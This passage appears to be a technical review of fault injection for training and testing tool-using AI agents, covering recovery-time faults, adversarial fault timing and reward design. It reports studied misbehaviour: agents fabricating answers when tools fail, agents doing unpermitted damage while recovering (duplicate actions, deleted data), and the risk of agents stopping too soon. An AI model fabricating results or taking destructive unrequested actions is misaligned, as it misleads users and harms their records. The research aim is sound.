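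Among trials with the same kind of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent noticed the fault, enough to raise a 56% chance of recovery to about 66%. When Kraishan also accounted for which model was running, the ratio fell to 1.29, enough to raise 56% to about 62%, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. Better models may simply notice more faults and recover more often. The measure of recovery is also noisy, because two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63% of the time. A missing tool was the only fault that clearly lowered recovery below that level, to 40%.

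*When Tools Lie* (2026) corrupted the results of tools that two Claude models used for mathematics. Haiku's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% and Sonnet's from 100% to 81%. Eight of the 221 corruptions came after the first tool call. The agent explicitly detected none of those eight, but it recovered and gave the right answer in every one of those runs. All eight came from two problems, so they provide almost no evidence about late faults in general.

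Agents can also notice a mistake and still fail. In the runs labelled for *Locating Hidden Failures*, agents never detected their first mistake in 38.5% of all runs and went on to solve the task in 30.5% of all runs. Even if every success had followed a detection, about half of the runs in which the agent noticed its mistake would still have failed.

A better test is to tell the agent about the fault and see what changes. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) does this on 80 of ToolMaze's hardest tasks, all with quiet faults. Its software adds a message to the faulty result with a description of the problem and a list of tools that could help. Woo and colleagues report that this raised success across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. Failure to notice the fault was therefore an obstacle, but most runs still failed even with this message. The four models ran without extended reasoning, which may have made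 the repair harder.

### Placing a fault so that position can be measured

None of these studies varies only the position of an error. *PAIR* varies distance but evaluates a reward model rather than an agent, and the memory trials change both the kind of entry and its position. The runs in *TrajAudit* contain different errors at different positions, and nearly all the corruptions in *When Tools Lie* affect the first call. It would therefore be a guess to claim that agents overlook early faults, or that they overlook late ones because the context is long.

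A tester could separate the effects of context length, distance and form by using one quiet fault, such as the $48 price, and one piece of contradicting evidence, such as the invoice. Adding twenty correct but unrelated steps before the false price lengthens the context. Moving those steps between the price and the invoice increases the distance between the two but keeps the total length the same when the agent reaches the invoice. Replacing the false price with an error message changes the form of the fault. The payment should come the same number of steps after the invoice in every version, so that the agent has equal time to act. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in noticing from 59% to 44%, the tester would need about 170 runs of each version, plus runs without a fault to measure false reports.

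For ordinary testing and training, the location of the evidence against a quiet fault is a better guide to where to inject it than the step number. If the agent's software clears or summarises old context, the tester should record when it does so, because a fault injected just before then may leave the agent with nothing to check it against. Loud faults are a poor choice for practising detection at any step, since agents already notice about nine in ten of them. They are better for practising the response, provided the tester delivers the error in the same role and format that the agent will meet in real use.

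## What happens when a fault strikes during recovery?

Error-handling code runs rarely, so its bugs can stay hidden for a long time. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied a random sample of 198 serious failures that users reported in five systems for storing and processing data across many machines. It classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or its data. In 44 of those (92%), the software signalled a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly.

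One of these failures occurred in HBase, a database that splits a table into smaller regions as it grows. The program removed the record of the old region, then hit a file-system error before creating the new ones. The error handler only logged the error, so the data was lost. Another occurred in HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines. Its developers wanted a storage machine to shut down if it had the wrong software version, but their handler caught every kind of error. When a glitch in the central server disrupted registration, every storage machine shut down.

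The 92% is the share of catastrophic failures that involved faulty error handling, not the probability that an error leads to a catastrophe. Yuan and colleagues note that their sample excludes the many errors that the software handled correctly. Faulty handling also contributed to about a quarter of the 150 less severe failures. Slightly over half of the sampled failures with faulty handling were therefore catastrophic, compared with about 3% of the rest. The 92% also doesn't measure the effect of a second fault. In both examples, a single fault exposed a handler that was already wrong, but a fault during recovery can strike a program or an agent that is handling the earlier fault correctly.

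In 23% of the catastrophes, the mistake was specific to the system, but any test that ran the faulty part of the handler would have exposed it. Yuan and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the handler and working backwards to a situation that reaches it, because random faults may never produce the necessary sequence of events. Triggering a state-conditioned fault when an agent starts recovering applies the same idea.

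### Faults during recovery in distributed systems

A recovery-time fault can be defined precisely by its dependence on an earlier fault. In *FATE and DESTINI*, Gunawi, Do and colleagues call two faults dependent if the point where the later one strikes appears only when the earlier one has fired. For example, if a program contacts a backup server only after the main server fails, a fault in that contact can occur only during recovery.

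One HDFS bug shows why a test may need two faults. HDFS keeps three copies of a block of data on different machines, so adding to the block should still work if two of them crash. When machine 2 crashes, HDFS tries to continue with machines 1 and 3, but a mismatch in its records makes it drop machine 1, which still works. If machine 3 then crashes, the operation fails and the copy on machine 1 becomes permanently inaccessible. A test with only the first crash could easily miss this bug, because machine 3 would still be running and could complete the operation.

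Testing every pair of crashes for this operation took 1,199 runs. Gunawi and colleagues reduced that to 112 by first injecting each fault alone and recording which new fault points appeared afterwards. If several faults led to the same recovery behaviour, they kept only one of them for the paired tests. Both searches found the same three bugs, and 7,720 runs, each with three crashes, revealed no others. Across all their tests, the team reported 16 new bugs in HDFS and found five that required more than one fault.

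Two faults are not always enough, though. One of the five bugs caused data loss only after a disk write error, a crash and a corrupted file, in that order. *Paper review. An Empirical Study on Crash Recovery Bugs* (2019) summarises a study of 103 crash-recovery bugs, 87% of which required at most three crashes and one reboot. A few faults can therefore expose most known bugs of this kind, if they strike at the right points. *Coverage Guided Fault Injection for Cloud Systems* presents a tool that searches for those points by trying different combinations of crashes and reboots, favouring combinations likely to make the program run new code. The tool found four previously unknown bugs.

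A single fault can also be enough if recovery conflicts with normal work. *CrashTuner* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) crashes a machine just before the system reads a record about a machine or job, or just after it writes one. In one bug, recovery replaces the record of a failed task with a new one, and another part of the program uses the new record before it is ready. CrashTuner found 21 new bugs in five systems, 10 of them critical, in 35 hours of testing. An agent with several sub-agents could have a similar problem if one restores a file while another is editing it.

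Recovery can also prolong the original problem. In the 2011 outage of Amazon Web Services that Yuan and colleagues describe, a configuration change sent traffic to a network that could not carry it, and machines began to fail. Machines that couldn't find space elsewhere kept searching without waiting long enough between attempts, and the extra traffic brought the service down. This resembles a metastable failure, which continues after its trigger is gone because the system's reaction sustains it. An agent can cause a small version of this by retrying a rate-limited tool so often that it stays over the limit. To reproduce this, the injector would have to keep returning the error until the agent waits, not for a fixed number of calls.

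### How an injector can tell that an agent is recovering

A conventional program begins recovery at a line of code that a tester can identify. Because an agent has no such line, the injector has to infer from the agent's calls when recovery has begun. After an initial fault, the injector can look for four signs of recovery.

| Sign | Rule for the injector | Ordinary behaviour that also fits the rule |
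|---|---|---|
| Retry | The agent repeats the failed call with the same or nearly the same arguments | Checking several times whether a slow job has finished |
| Changed tool | The agent calls another tool that can do the job of the failed one | Using that tool for a later part of the plan |
| Rollback | The agent cancels, deletes or restores something it changed earlier | An undo that the task asks for |
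| Re-reading | The agent reads a record again, or reads one it has just tried to change | Routine final checks |

Duan and colleagues labelled similar moments in their study of natural errors. They defined recognition as the first step where the agent acknowledges an error or tries to correct it, and recovery as the first step where the environment meets a condition written for that error. For an injected fault, the tester can write this condition in advance, such as "the payment record shows exactly one refund of $84". The injector can then treat the agent as recovering between the first sign in the table and the step where the condition holds.

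The detector will miss some recoveries. In 172 of the 725 errors that agents repaired (24%), Duan and colleagues found no identifiable moment of recognition, because the agent continued its task and the problem went away. When agents on desktop tasks visibly recognised an error and went on to repair it, they did so within two more steps in 73% of cases. The injector should therefore fire on the call that reveals the recovery, since the recovery may be over before a second sign appears.

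In the refund run, suppose the payment at step 23 goes through but the tool reports a timeout. A careful agent then reads the payment record, which matches the re-reading rule. The injector could make this lookup time out too. The agent then wouldn't know whether it had paid, and should wait or ask a person. Alternatively, the injector could return a copy of the record from before the payment, which might lead the agent to pay twice. This quieter fault is a fair test only if the agent can find out that the copy is old, for example from a timestamp.

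When every call has the same chance of a fault, some faults will strike during recovery by accident. At Chen and colleagues' default rate of 40%, a two-call recovery has a 64% chance of hitting another fault, compared with 10% at a rate of 5%. Results from a high constant rate therefore combine the effect of the original fault with the effect of disrupted recoveries.

### When the retry fails too

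The simplest fault during recovery is a persistent one, which also affects the retry. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. They designed each task to have an alternative way to reach the answer. Three of the nine fault types gave each retry a 50% chance of success, while the other six persisted. The table shows how the 2,100 faulted runs ended. A fabricated answer is a wrong or unsupported answer that the agent presented as fact. An honest failure is a run in which the agent admitted that it lacked the data or gave no answer.

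| Fault | Effect on a retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 50% chance of success | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 50% chance of success | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Locked database | 50% chance of success | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Program stops with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
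| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Partial result | Incomplete again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |

Agents can evidently recover after a retry fails. They recovered from stopped programs and "not found" errors about as often as from faults that a retry could clear. These recovery rates are only roughly comparable, because each fault applied to a different subset of the tasks.

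Agents did much worse when permissions were denied, partly because the test software stopped them from changing the permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues removed that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these faults rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%. The damage from a persistent fault depends on whether the agent has another way to do the job and can use it.

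Persistence did much more harm in ToolMaze, where agents were less than half as likely to respond correctly to an explicit error if it was permanent. This may be because Kaynar and colleagues' agents had only eight tools, including a command line that can replace several of the others, whereas ToolMaze's agents had to find a substitute among specialised tools.

Kaynar and colleagues found that, on persistent faults, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. These frequent retriers were also right less often, in 10.9% of runs compared with 45.1%, and nearly all their other runs were honest failures.

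These numbers don't show that retrying makes agents more honest or less successful. The agents chose how often to retry, and they probably retried most when nothing else worked. The low-retry group also includes the runs with partial results, which look like successes, so the agent has no reason to retry. In one such run, an agent added up half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the right figure was $48,750.

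A more controlled experiment kept the tool and the timing of the fault the same and changed only what the call returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with a misleading partial result, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit denial. A retry that returns something plausible may therefore be more dangerous than one that fails again, but none of the nine fault types returns an error first and then a false result on the retry.

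### When the recovery does the damage

An agent can also cause a new problem while trying to fix the original one. Some agents write blocks of code that make several changes. If a block fails partway through, its earlier changes have already taken effect, and an agent that rewrites and reruns the whole block may make them again. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, measured how often this happens without injected faults. They replayed recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and compared the apps' databases before and after the failed block and at the end of the run.

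In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the agent then made a change that the task did not allow, and the damage always remained at the end of the run. After weighting for how they sampled the runs, Trofimov and Novikov estimate a rate of 24.6%, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In four, it deleted existing data, for example by emptying a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run. In the other six, it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product.

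The rate for current agents could be quite different. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from a shopping app. Models from before 2025 did harm in 18 of 61 cases, compared with 12 of 82 for models from 2025 and 2026, but one small model, gpt-oss-20b, produced most of the newer cases, so the lower rate isn't good evidence of general progress. Some of the wrong orders may also have been ordinary planning mistakes unrelated to the failed block.

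Given these results, the middle of a multi-part change is a good place to inject a fault, because the agent then has to work out which parts took effect. The tester should then compare the final records with what the task required, because a rule that looked for repeated calls found 75% of the duplicates but only 41% of all harmful recoveries.

Fixed identifiers prevented repeated actions in Xu's tests, but whether they work also depends on who supplies them. In a 17-case pilot, Trofimov and Novikov asked gpt-oss-20b to assign identifiers to its own operations. This did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave a repeated operation a new identifier.

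Recovery features can fail too. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked for public evidence on 50 systems that run AI agents and found 128 reports of someone using a recovery feature in a real run. The run recovered fully in 19 reports, recovered partially in 54, and failed to recover in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Resuming from a saved checkpoint led to full recovery in one of 27 reports, and rollback did in one of 15. Using logs led to full recovery in seven of 25 reports, with no outright failures, because the logs helped people work out what had gone wrong.

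These numbers are not failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the evidence from users consists only of GitHub issues, which people mostly file when something breaks. The reports are more useful as a source of realistic faults during recovery. In one, a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In another, Kilo Code's revert function undid the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents. A tester could reproduce the Kilo Code problem by making a rollback restore only some of the files but report success, then checking whether the agent inspects the rest.

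### Several errors in one run

Cascading faults are harder to study because runs with several errors differ from other runs in many ways. In Duan and colleagues' data, agents that repaired only some of their errors completed no more tasks than those that repaired none. But the groups may differ in task difficulty, and a partly repaired run must have at least two errors, while a fully repaired or unrepaired run can have just one.

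Duan and colleagues also paired each repaired error with every later error in the same run. Agents repaired the later error in 76.0% of pairs where both errors were the same type, such as typing into the wrong field twice, but in 47.5% of pairs with different types. This may mean agents reuse what worked earlier in the run.

The same pattern could arise without any learning if some types of error are easier to repair. Suppose agents repair half of all error types 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time. An agent that has repaired one error has probably met an easy type, so it will repair the next error of that type about 75% of the time. These results still give testers a reason to vary the fault type, because a run that repeats one fault may show only that the agent can handle that fault.

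*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) tested models on partly finished plans that already contained errors. Each model received the plan and the latest tool results, then had to diagnose the problem and write a new plan. In the easier set, the errors came from the most recent round of tool calls. In the harder set, older errors had spread to later rounds or new errors had appeared alongside them. The repair score, from 0 to 100, combines the structure of the new plan, the diagnosis and the efficiency of the repair. A language model judged most of the score.

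| Model | Repair score, recent errors | Repair score, spreading or multiple errors | Tasks completed, recent errors | Tasks completed, spreading or multiple errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 44.7 | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.5 | 41.1 | 91.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.2 | 59.2 | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2 | 66.9 | 94.8% | 94.1% |

The harder set lowered every model's repair score, but most of the stronger models lost only one to three points. Task completion fell by less than 1.5 points for all 17 model settings. The tools were simulated, and a model could usually reach the goal by replanning, even if it made unnecessary calls. In terms of the three-state model, few errors seem to have become permanent. The same errors could do far more damage in a shop where each unnecessary call might issue a payment.

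Guan and colleagues built part of the harder set by injecting further errors into the later steps of runs that already had one, which comes close to a deliberate cascade. But the two sets also differ in the age of the errors and the length of the history, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the number of errors alone. Guan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to prefer repairs with higher scores, which raised its completion rate by about 2.5 points on both sets. They did not train a separate model on each set, so the result doesn't show which kind of error is more useful for training.

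### Isolating the effect of a recovery-time fault

A fault during recovery can't be tested alone, because the recovery call exists only after the initial fault. This rules out the usual way to measure how two faults interact, which is to run the task with neither fault, with each one alone and with both. Comparing agents that met a fault during recovery with all other agents would also be misleading. An agent has to notice the initial fault before it starts to recover, so the group that met the second fault would contain the runs in which the agent was more attentive.

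A fairer experiment gives every run the same initial fault and waits until the injector detects a recovery. It then assigns the run at random to one of three groups:

- The agent meets no further fault.
- A second fault strikes the recovery immediately.
- The same second fault strikes a similar call after the agent has finished recovering, or at a fixed later step if it hasn't.

Runs with an immediate fault and runs with a delayed fault have the same number and kind of faults, so a difference between them comes from the timing. A delayed fault leaves the agent fewer steps to respond, so the tester should keep the delay short or allow extra steps at the end.

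The tester should also decide in advance when to check the result. Gunawi and colleagues wait until all background repairs have finished, because a system that is still recovering can look broken when it is working correctly. In the refund run, a check between a cancelled payment and its replacement would find no refund. The tester should separately count runs in which the agent never started to recover, because the second fault could not occur in them.

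## How can faults be timed so that the agent can still recover?

An adversary rewarded only when the agent fails does best by making the task impossible. The refund agent can't pay anyone if the payment tool never works again, so an adversary that is allowed to disable the tool permanently has no incentive to find subtler faults. A fault budget doesn't prevent this, because one permanent fault is enough to make the task impossible.

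In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) had an adversary place the walls and goal in mazes. When they trained it only to lower the agent's reward, it tended to build mazes with unreachable goals. In another test, an adversary twisted the joints of a hopping robot. They limited its force to a tenth of the robot's strength at first and raised the limit to the robot's full strength over 300 training rounds. The adversary then held the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training.

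Agents can also learn bad habits from impossible tasks. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, put an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava and had it search for a hidden goal. The agent lost 1 point per step and 15 points for touching lava. An adversary that chose the goal's location learned to put it in the lava, and the agent learned to jump in at once, because searching only added to its losses. A tool-using agent that loses points for every call could similarly learn to give up at the first error.

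### Why a group needs both successes and failures

In group-relative training, rollouts with equal rewards all have an advantage of zero, so the agent learns nothing from them. Let p be the chance that the agent still completes the task after the fault, and G the number of rollouts in the group. If the rollouts are independent, they all succeed with probability pᴳ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. Otherwise the group is mixed, so

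chance of a mixed group = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula, which peaks at p = 0.5 and is close to Gp when p is small. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a related result that a trainer who samples until both outcomes have occurred needs 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts on average. The last column below uses this result.

| Chance of success after the fault | Mixed group, 8 rollouts | Mixed group, 16 rollouts | Average rollouts until both outcomes occur |
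|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | 3 |
| 20% | 83% | 97% | 5 |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 10 |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 20 |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 100 |

The formula is symmetric, so a fault that the agent handles 95% of the time wastes as many groups as one it handles 5% of the time. Groups are often wasted even without faults. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a training run on mathematics problems with eight rollouts per group and found no variation in reward at 59% of training steps. That share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late in training.

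*DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards uniform groups and samples more tasks until the batch is full. This keeps every update useful, but the discarded runs still use compute. At a success rate of 1%, getting one successful run to compare with the failures in the forty-step refund task would take about 4,000 tool calls.

Even a mixed group, with both successes and failures, can give a poor training signal. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when only one rollout succeeds, everything the agent learns about success comes from that run. At a 5% success rate, 83% of mixed groups of eight have only one success. That rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, which reinforces its irrelevant choices along with the repair.

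Long tasks make it more likely that every run in a group fails. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses a simple model where the agent must get every step right. Over forty steps, the chance that a group of eight runs has both successes and failures falls from 67% to 11% when accuracy per step drops from 95% to 90%. Faults that make each step only slightly harder can therefore remove most of the training signal.

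The timing of a single fault can do the same. In the earlier example, the refund agent has a 10% chance of noticing a false price at each step. If it can't undo the payment at step 23, 99% of groups of eight are mixed when the false price arrives at step 16, compared with 57% when it arrives at step 21. When it arrives at step 22, the agent has no time to notice it, so every run fails and the agent learns nothing from them.

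### What makes a fault unrecoverable

| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No alternative path | The payment tool stays down and no other tool can pay | Finish the task with the fault in place, using a script or a stronger agent |
| Irreversible action | The agent has cancelled an order that the shop can't reinstate | Compare the records with the goal and look for permitted calls that would remove the difference |
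| Too few steps left | A tool fails at step 39, the repair takes three calls, and the limit is 40 steps | Add the calls in the shortest repair to those the task still needs |
| Point of no return already passed | The agent has settled on the wrong order and never looks at the right one | Continue the run several times from just after the fault |

Carrying out the repair is a safer way to check that an agent can recover from a fault than reasoning from a list of tools. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) made tasks infeasible by removing the tools they seemed to depend on. People who checked 283 of these tasks confirmed that over 94% were infeasible, so the agent may still have been able to complete a few of them. A tester who assumes that a substitute tool will work can make the opposite mistake and treat a fault as recoverable when it isn't.

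Before interrupting a payment, a tester should also confirm that the agent can look up whether the money has gone out. Otherwise the agent can only guess whether to retry, and a lucky guess would earn the same reward as a careful recovery.

If the step limit is the only obstacle, the tester can raise it by the number of steps the repair needs. The point of no return is harder to establish because it depends on the agent. If the agent fails all eight of eight attempts, the tester can be 95% confident only that its chance of success is below 31%. Failing 32 out of 32 lowers that bound to 9%. A more skilled agent may also be able to repair the fault easily, in which case the fault is worth keeping for later in training.

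### Changing what the adversary earns

Dennis and colleagues' solution, PAIRED, adds a second agent that works with the adversary. They call it the antagonist, and the agent they want to train the protagonist. Both attempt each environment that the adversary creates, and the adversary earns the difference between their rewards:

regret = reward of the antagonist − reward of the protagonist

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible environment, because both agents fail, so it has to find tasks that the antagonist can do and the protagonist can't. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues estimate regret over several attempts by subtracting the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best. If faster solutions get more reward, the adversary does best by proposing the easiest task that the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist finishes it quickly. As the protagonist improves,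 the adversary has to propose harder tasks.

After training, the protagonist succeeded in 40% of attempts at an unfamiliar labyrinth and 18% at another difficult maze. Agents trained against the purely hostile adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither. Each percentage comes from only 50 attempts. The adversary can make different choices at each step, so the method could also decide when a tool fails. But the method depends on how capable the antagonist is, because the adversary gets no reward for a fault that neither agent can yet repair, even when a repair exists.

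Choosing tasks by regret also doesn't always find the hardest one an agent could do. Lanier and colleagues wanted agents that perform well in the worst realistic case, so their method, FARR, sets a minimum reward λ. A condition is feasible if an agent trained specifically for it could earn at least λ. The adversary is trained to lower the protagonist's reward as usual, but receives a large penalty for choosing an infeasible condition.

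The invented faults below show how the objectives differ.

| Fault in the refund run | Current agent succeeds | Well-trained agent succeeds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool down for good | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Receipt lost and payment record briefly unavailable | 20% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Payment call dropped but reported as successful | 40% | 95% | 0.55 |
| Timeout on the first lookup | 95% | 97% | 0.02 |

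A purely hostile adversary would take down the payment tool, and one rewarded for regret would drop the payment call. With λ at 0.5, FARR would choose the lost receipt, which is the hardest fault that a well-trained agent repairs at least half the time. With λ at 0.8, it would choose the dropped payment call.

On the lava platform, FARR produced the best worst-case performance among feasible goals. Choosing goals by regret kept most of them out of the lava but led to worse performance in the hardest feasible cases. FARR also did well on three simulated robots, although choosing conditions by regret or at random was sometimes adequate there, depending on λ. FARR's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, because Lanier and colleagues trained a separate agent for every condition they considered. They also found new conditions by random search, which would be slow with many combinations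 of step, tool and fault.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret for language models with less compute. One model writes training environments as programs, with a hint for each, then attempts each environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The estimated regret is the difference in average reward between the two sets of attempts. It makes up 40% of the model's reward for designing environments. The other 60% is highest when the model succeeds in 40–60% of its attempts without the hint, a range in which nearly every group of attempts includes both successes and failures.

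Training this way raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score by 5.7 points on BFCL, a test of multi-turn tool calls, and by 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent. These gains are relative to the untrained model, so they don't show how much regret contributed. In a separate experiment with games, the method beat the best fixed set of environments by 5.3 points on average. But late in that run, the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time in only about a third of new environments.

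SPADE creates whole tasks, but a fault injector could use the same estimate. The injector has a record of what it broke, so it can write the hint itself, such as "the payment record shows whether the refund went through". If the agent did much better with the hint, that would mean it could make the repair but hadn't worked out what was wrong. No improvement would mean the fault was too easy, too hard or impossible, or the hint was poor. Purely hostile adversaries are also still used for language models, as in *COvolve* (2026), which trains against one and suggests regret as a future way to avoid unsolvable levels.

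### Fixing solvability in advance

BENCH2ROBUST avoids the estimate altogether by deciding before each run whether recovery is possible. The injector works as follows:

1. Choose a scenario. In a retry run, no tool is permanently blocked. In a switch run, the injector picks two tools that can do the same job and blocks one of them. In an impossible run, it blocks every path to completing the task.
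2. If the agent calls a blocked tool, refuse the call and leave the records unchanged.
3. For any other call, draw a random fault with a 40% chance, unless the run has already had five random faults or the same tool has just failed twice in a row.
4. For a loud fault, return an error without carrying out the call. For a quiet fault, carry out the call and corrupt the result.
5. If there is no fault, return the true result.

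The third attempt always gets through, so chance can't turn a retry run into an impossible one. Chen and colleagues introduce the scenarios in five phases. To leave the fourth, the agent has to hand more than half of the impossible runs over to a person without getting worse at the others.

| Phase | Most random faults per run | Retry | Switch | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
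| 2 | 2 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 5 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 30% | 45% | 25% |

The reward also makes uniform groups rarer, through partial credit:

completed task: efficiency × repetition

unfinished task: 0.3 × (required actions done / all required actions) × repetition

Efficiency is 1 for up to 12 steps, then falls by 0.02 per step to a minimum of 0.3. Repetition is normally 1, but drops to 0.5 after three identical calls and to 0 after four. A refund agent that pays the customer but never orders the replacement would get a reward of 0.15, so eight failed rollouts can still differ in reward. The repetition factor also penalises some correct recoveries. If a tool fails twice and works on the third identical call, the agent loses half its reward.

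The main test used Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 402 customer-service tasks that it had not seen in training. Chen and colleagues also added notes to the agent's prompt that listed how often past runs recovered from each error, which tools can replace each other, and rules such as retrying at least once. They also used the notes during training, because the untrained model usually did not recover often enough to learn from its own successes.

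| | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, with extra substitute tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained model with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained model | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained model with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training helped, but the notes alone helped more. Training and notes together raised success by 22 points when each call had a 40% chance of a fault, and by 9 points when the chance was 5%. Each trained model comes from a single training run, and no comparison removes the scenarios while keeping the training the same. The experiment therefore shows that the whole method works, but not how much of the gain comes from controlling solvability.

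The scenarios also address only one cause of unrecoverable faults, the lack of an alternative path. They don't control when the random faults occur, so training is still biased towards early faults, as it is with any constant fault rate. All five substitute tools that Chen and colleagues added to the shop look up information, so none of them gives the agent another way to pay when a payment fails. And because a loud fault always stops the call before it takes effect, the agent never practises on a payment that goes through but whose receipt is lost, where retrying without checking would pay twice.

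### Mixing clean and faulty rollouts

Another approach is to keep faults out of some rollouts. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in NoisyAgent, which disturbs tool results with errors, missing data, false data or irrelevant detail, and makes some simulated users vague, inconsistent or long-winded. The changes to the users preserve the underlying task so that it stays solvable.

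Training starts without noise. For each task, the trainer compares the success rates of clean and noisy rollouts:

gap = success rate without noise − success rate with noise

When the gap falls below 0.05, the trainer makes the noise more severe and applies it to more of the rollouts, up to half. This adapts the difficulty to the agent, but the gap can also be small because the agent fails with or without noise. On travel-booking tests, for example, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model solved 1.75% of tasks without noise and 0.75% with it. That gap of 0.01 is below the threshold, even though the model had hardly learned the task. A trainer could avoid this by also requiring a minimum success rate without noise before making the noise harder.

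NoisyAgent calculates advantages separately for clean and faulty rollouts, whereas BENCH2ROBUST compares eight clean and eight faulty rollouts with one common average. Suppose the agent succeeds in 64% of clean rollouts and 20% of faulty ones, and the reward is 1 or 0. With a common average, clean rollouts get an average advantage of +0.45 and faulty ones −0.45, however well the agent responded to the faults. These offsets mostly cancel out over many groups, because the agent didn't choose which rollouts had faults, but they add noise within each group. With separate averages, a success despite faults gets an advantage of +2.0 instead of about +1.2.

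A shared average for clean and faulty rollouts can also hide a fault that the agent can't recover from. If all the clean rollouts succeed and all the faulty ones fail, the group has mixed results, but only because of the fault. With separate averages for clean and faulty rollouts, every rollout correctly gets an advantage of zero.

Across six sets of noisy tasks and two model sizes, NoisyAgent beat the best of three standard training methods by 1.25 to 6.5 percentage points. It was also 0.5 to 2 points better without noise. The trained agent succeeded on 23 noisy shop tasks that the untrained agent failed. In 78% of those failures, the untrained agent had gathered all the information it needed but never made the decisive call. The table shows the results on food-delivery tasks when Chen, Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method.

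| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Success with noise | Success without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Noise at a fixed level | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| No training | 11.75% | 13.75% |

Agents trained with noise in every rollout did worse than agents trained with none, even on noisy tasks. This is good evidence for keeping some clean rollouts, which let the agent learn the task while it learns to handle faults. Adjusting the noise level added only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. None of the variants replaced the separate averages with a common one, so the benefit of separate averages is untested.

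### Faults that the agent should report

Training on recoverable faults is efficient, but an agent trained only on them may learn that every task has a solution. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) compared agents trained by imitation with agents trained by reinforcement learning on requests they had no tools to fulfil. Both rarely refused. The imitation-trained agents tended to overlook the error, while those trained by reinforcement learning recognised it but still produced an answer. The paper attributes this to rewards designed on the assumption that every problem is solvable. Kaynar and colleagues also saw agents invent results while the tool's error message was still in their context.

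*AgentAbstain* (2026) discusses the argument that when tests count only completed tasks, agents learn to comply even when they should stop. One proposed safeguard checks each call before it runs. If the agent lacks information, verification or authority, the safeguard directs it to ask a question, make a limited check or hand the task over.

BENCH2ROBUST includes impossible runs for this reason, but it doesn't reward the agent for stopping correctly. The tests it builds on give no credit for an unsolvable task, and Chen and colleagues feared that a reward for stopping would make the agent stop too soon. Instead, they used the notes to tell the agent to hand over only after trying retries and substitutes. The share of runs it handed over rose from 23.7% before the impossible scenario was introduced to 33.3% afterwards. By then up to a quarter of runs were impossible, so the increase doesn't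 show whether the agent stopped in the right ones.

The danger of stopping too soon depends on the size of the reward. Let q be the chance, given what the agent has seen, that the task is impossible. Let p be its chance of success if it continues and the task is solvable, and w the reward for stopping when the task is impossible. If stopping earns nothing in a solvable run, the agent gains by stopping when

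q × w > (1 − q) × p

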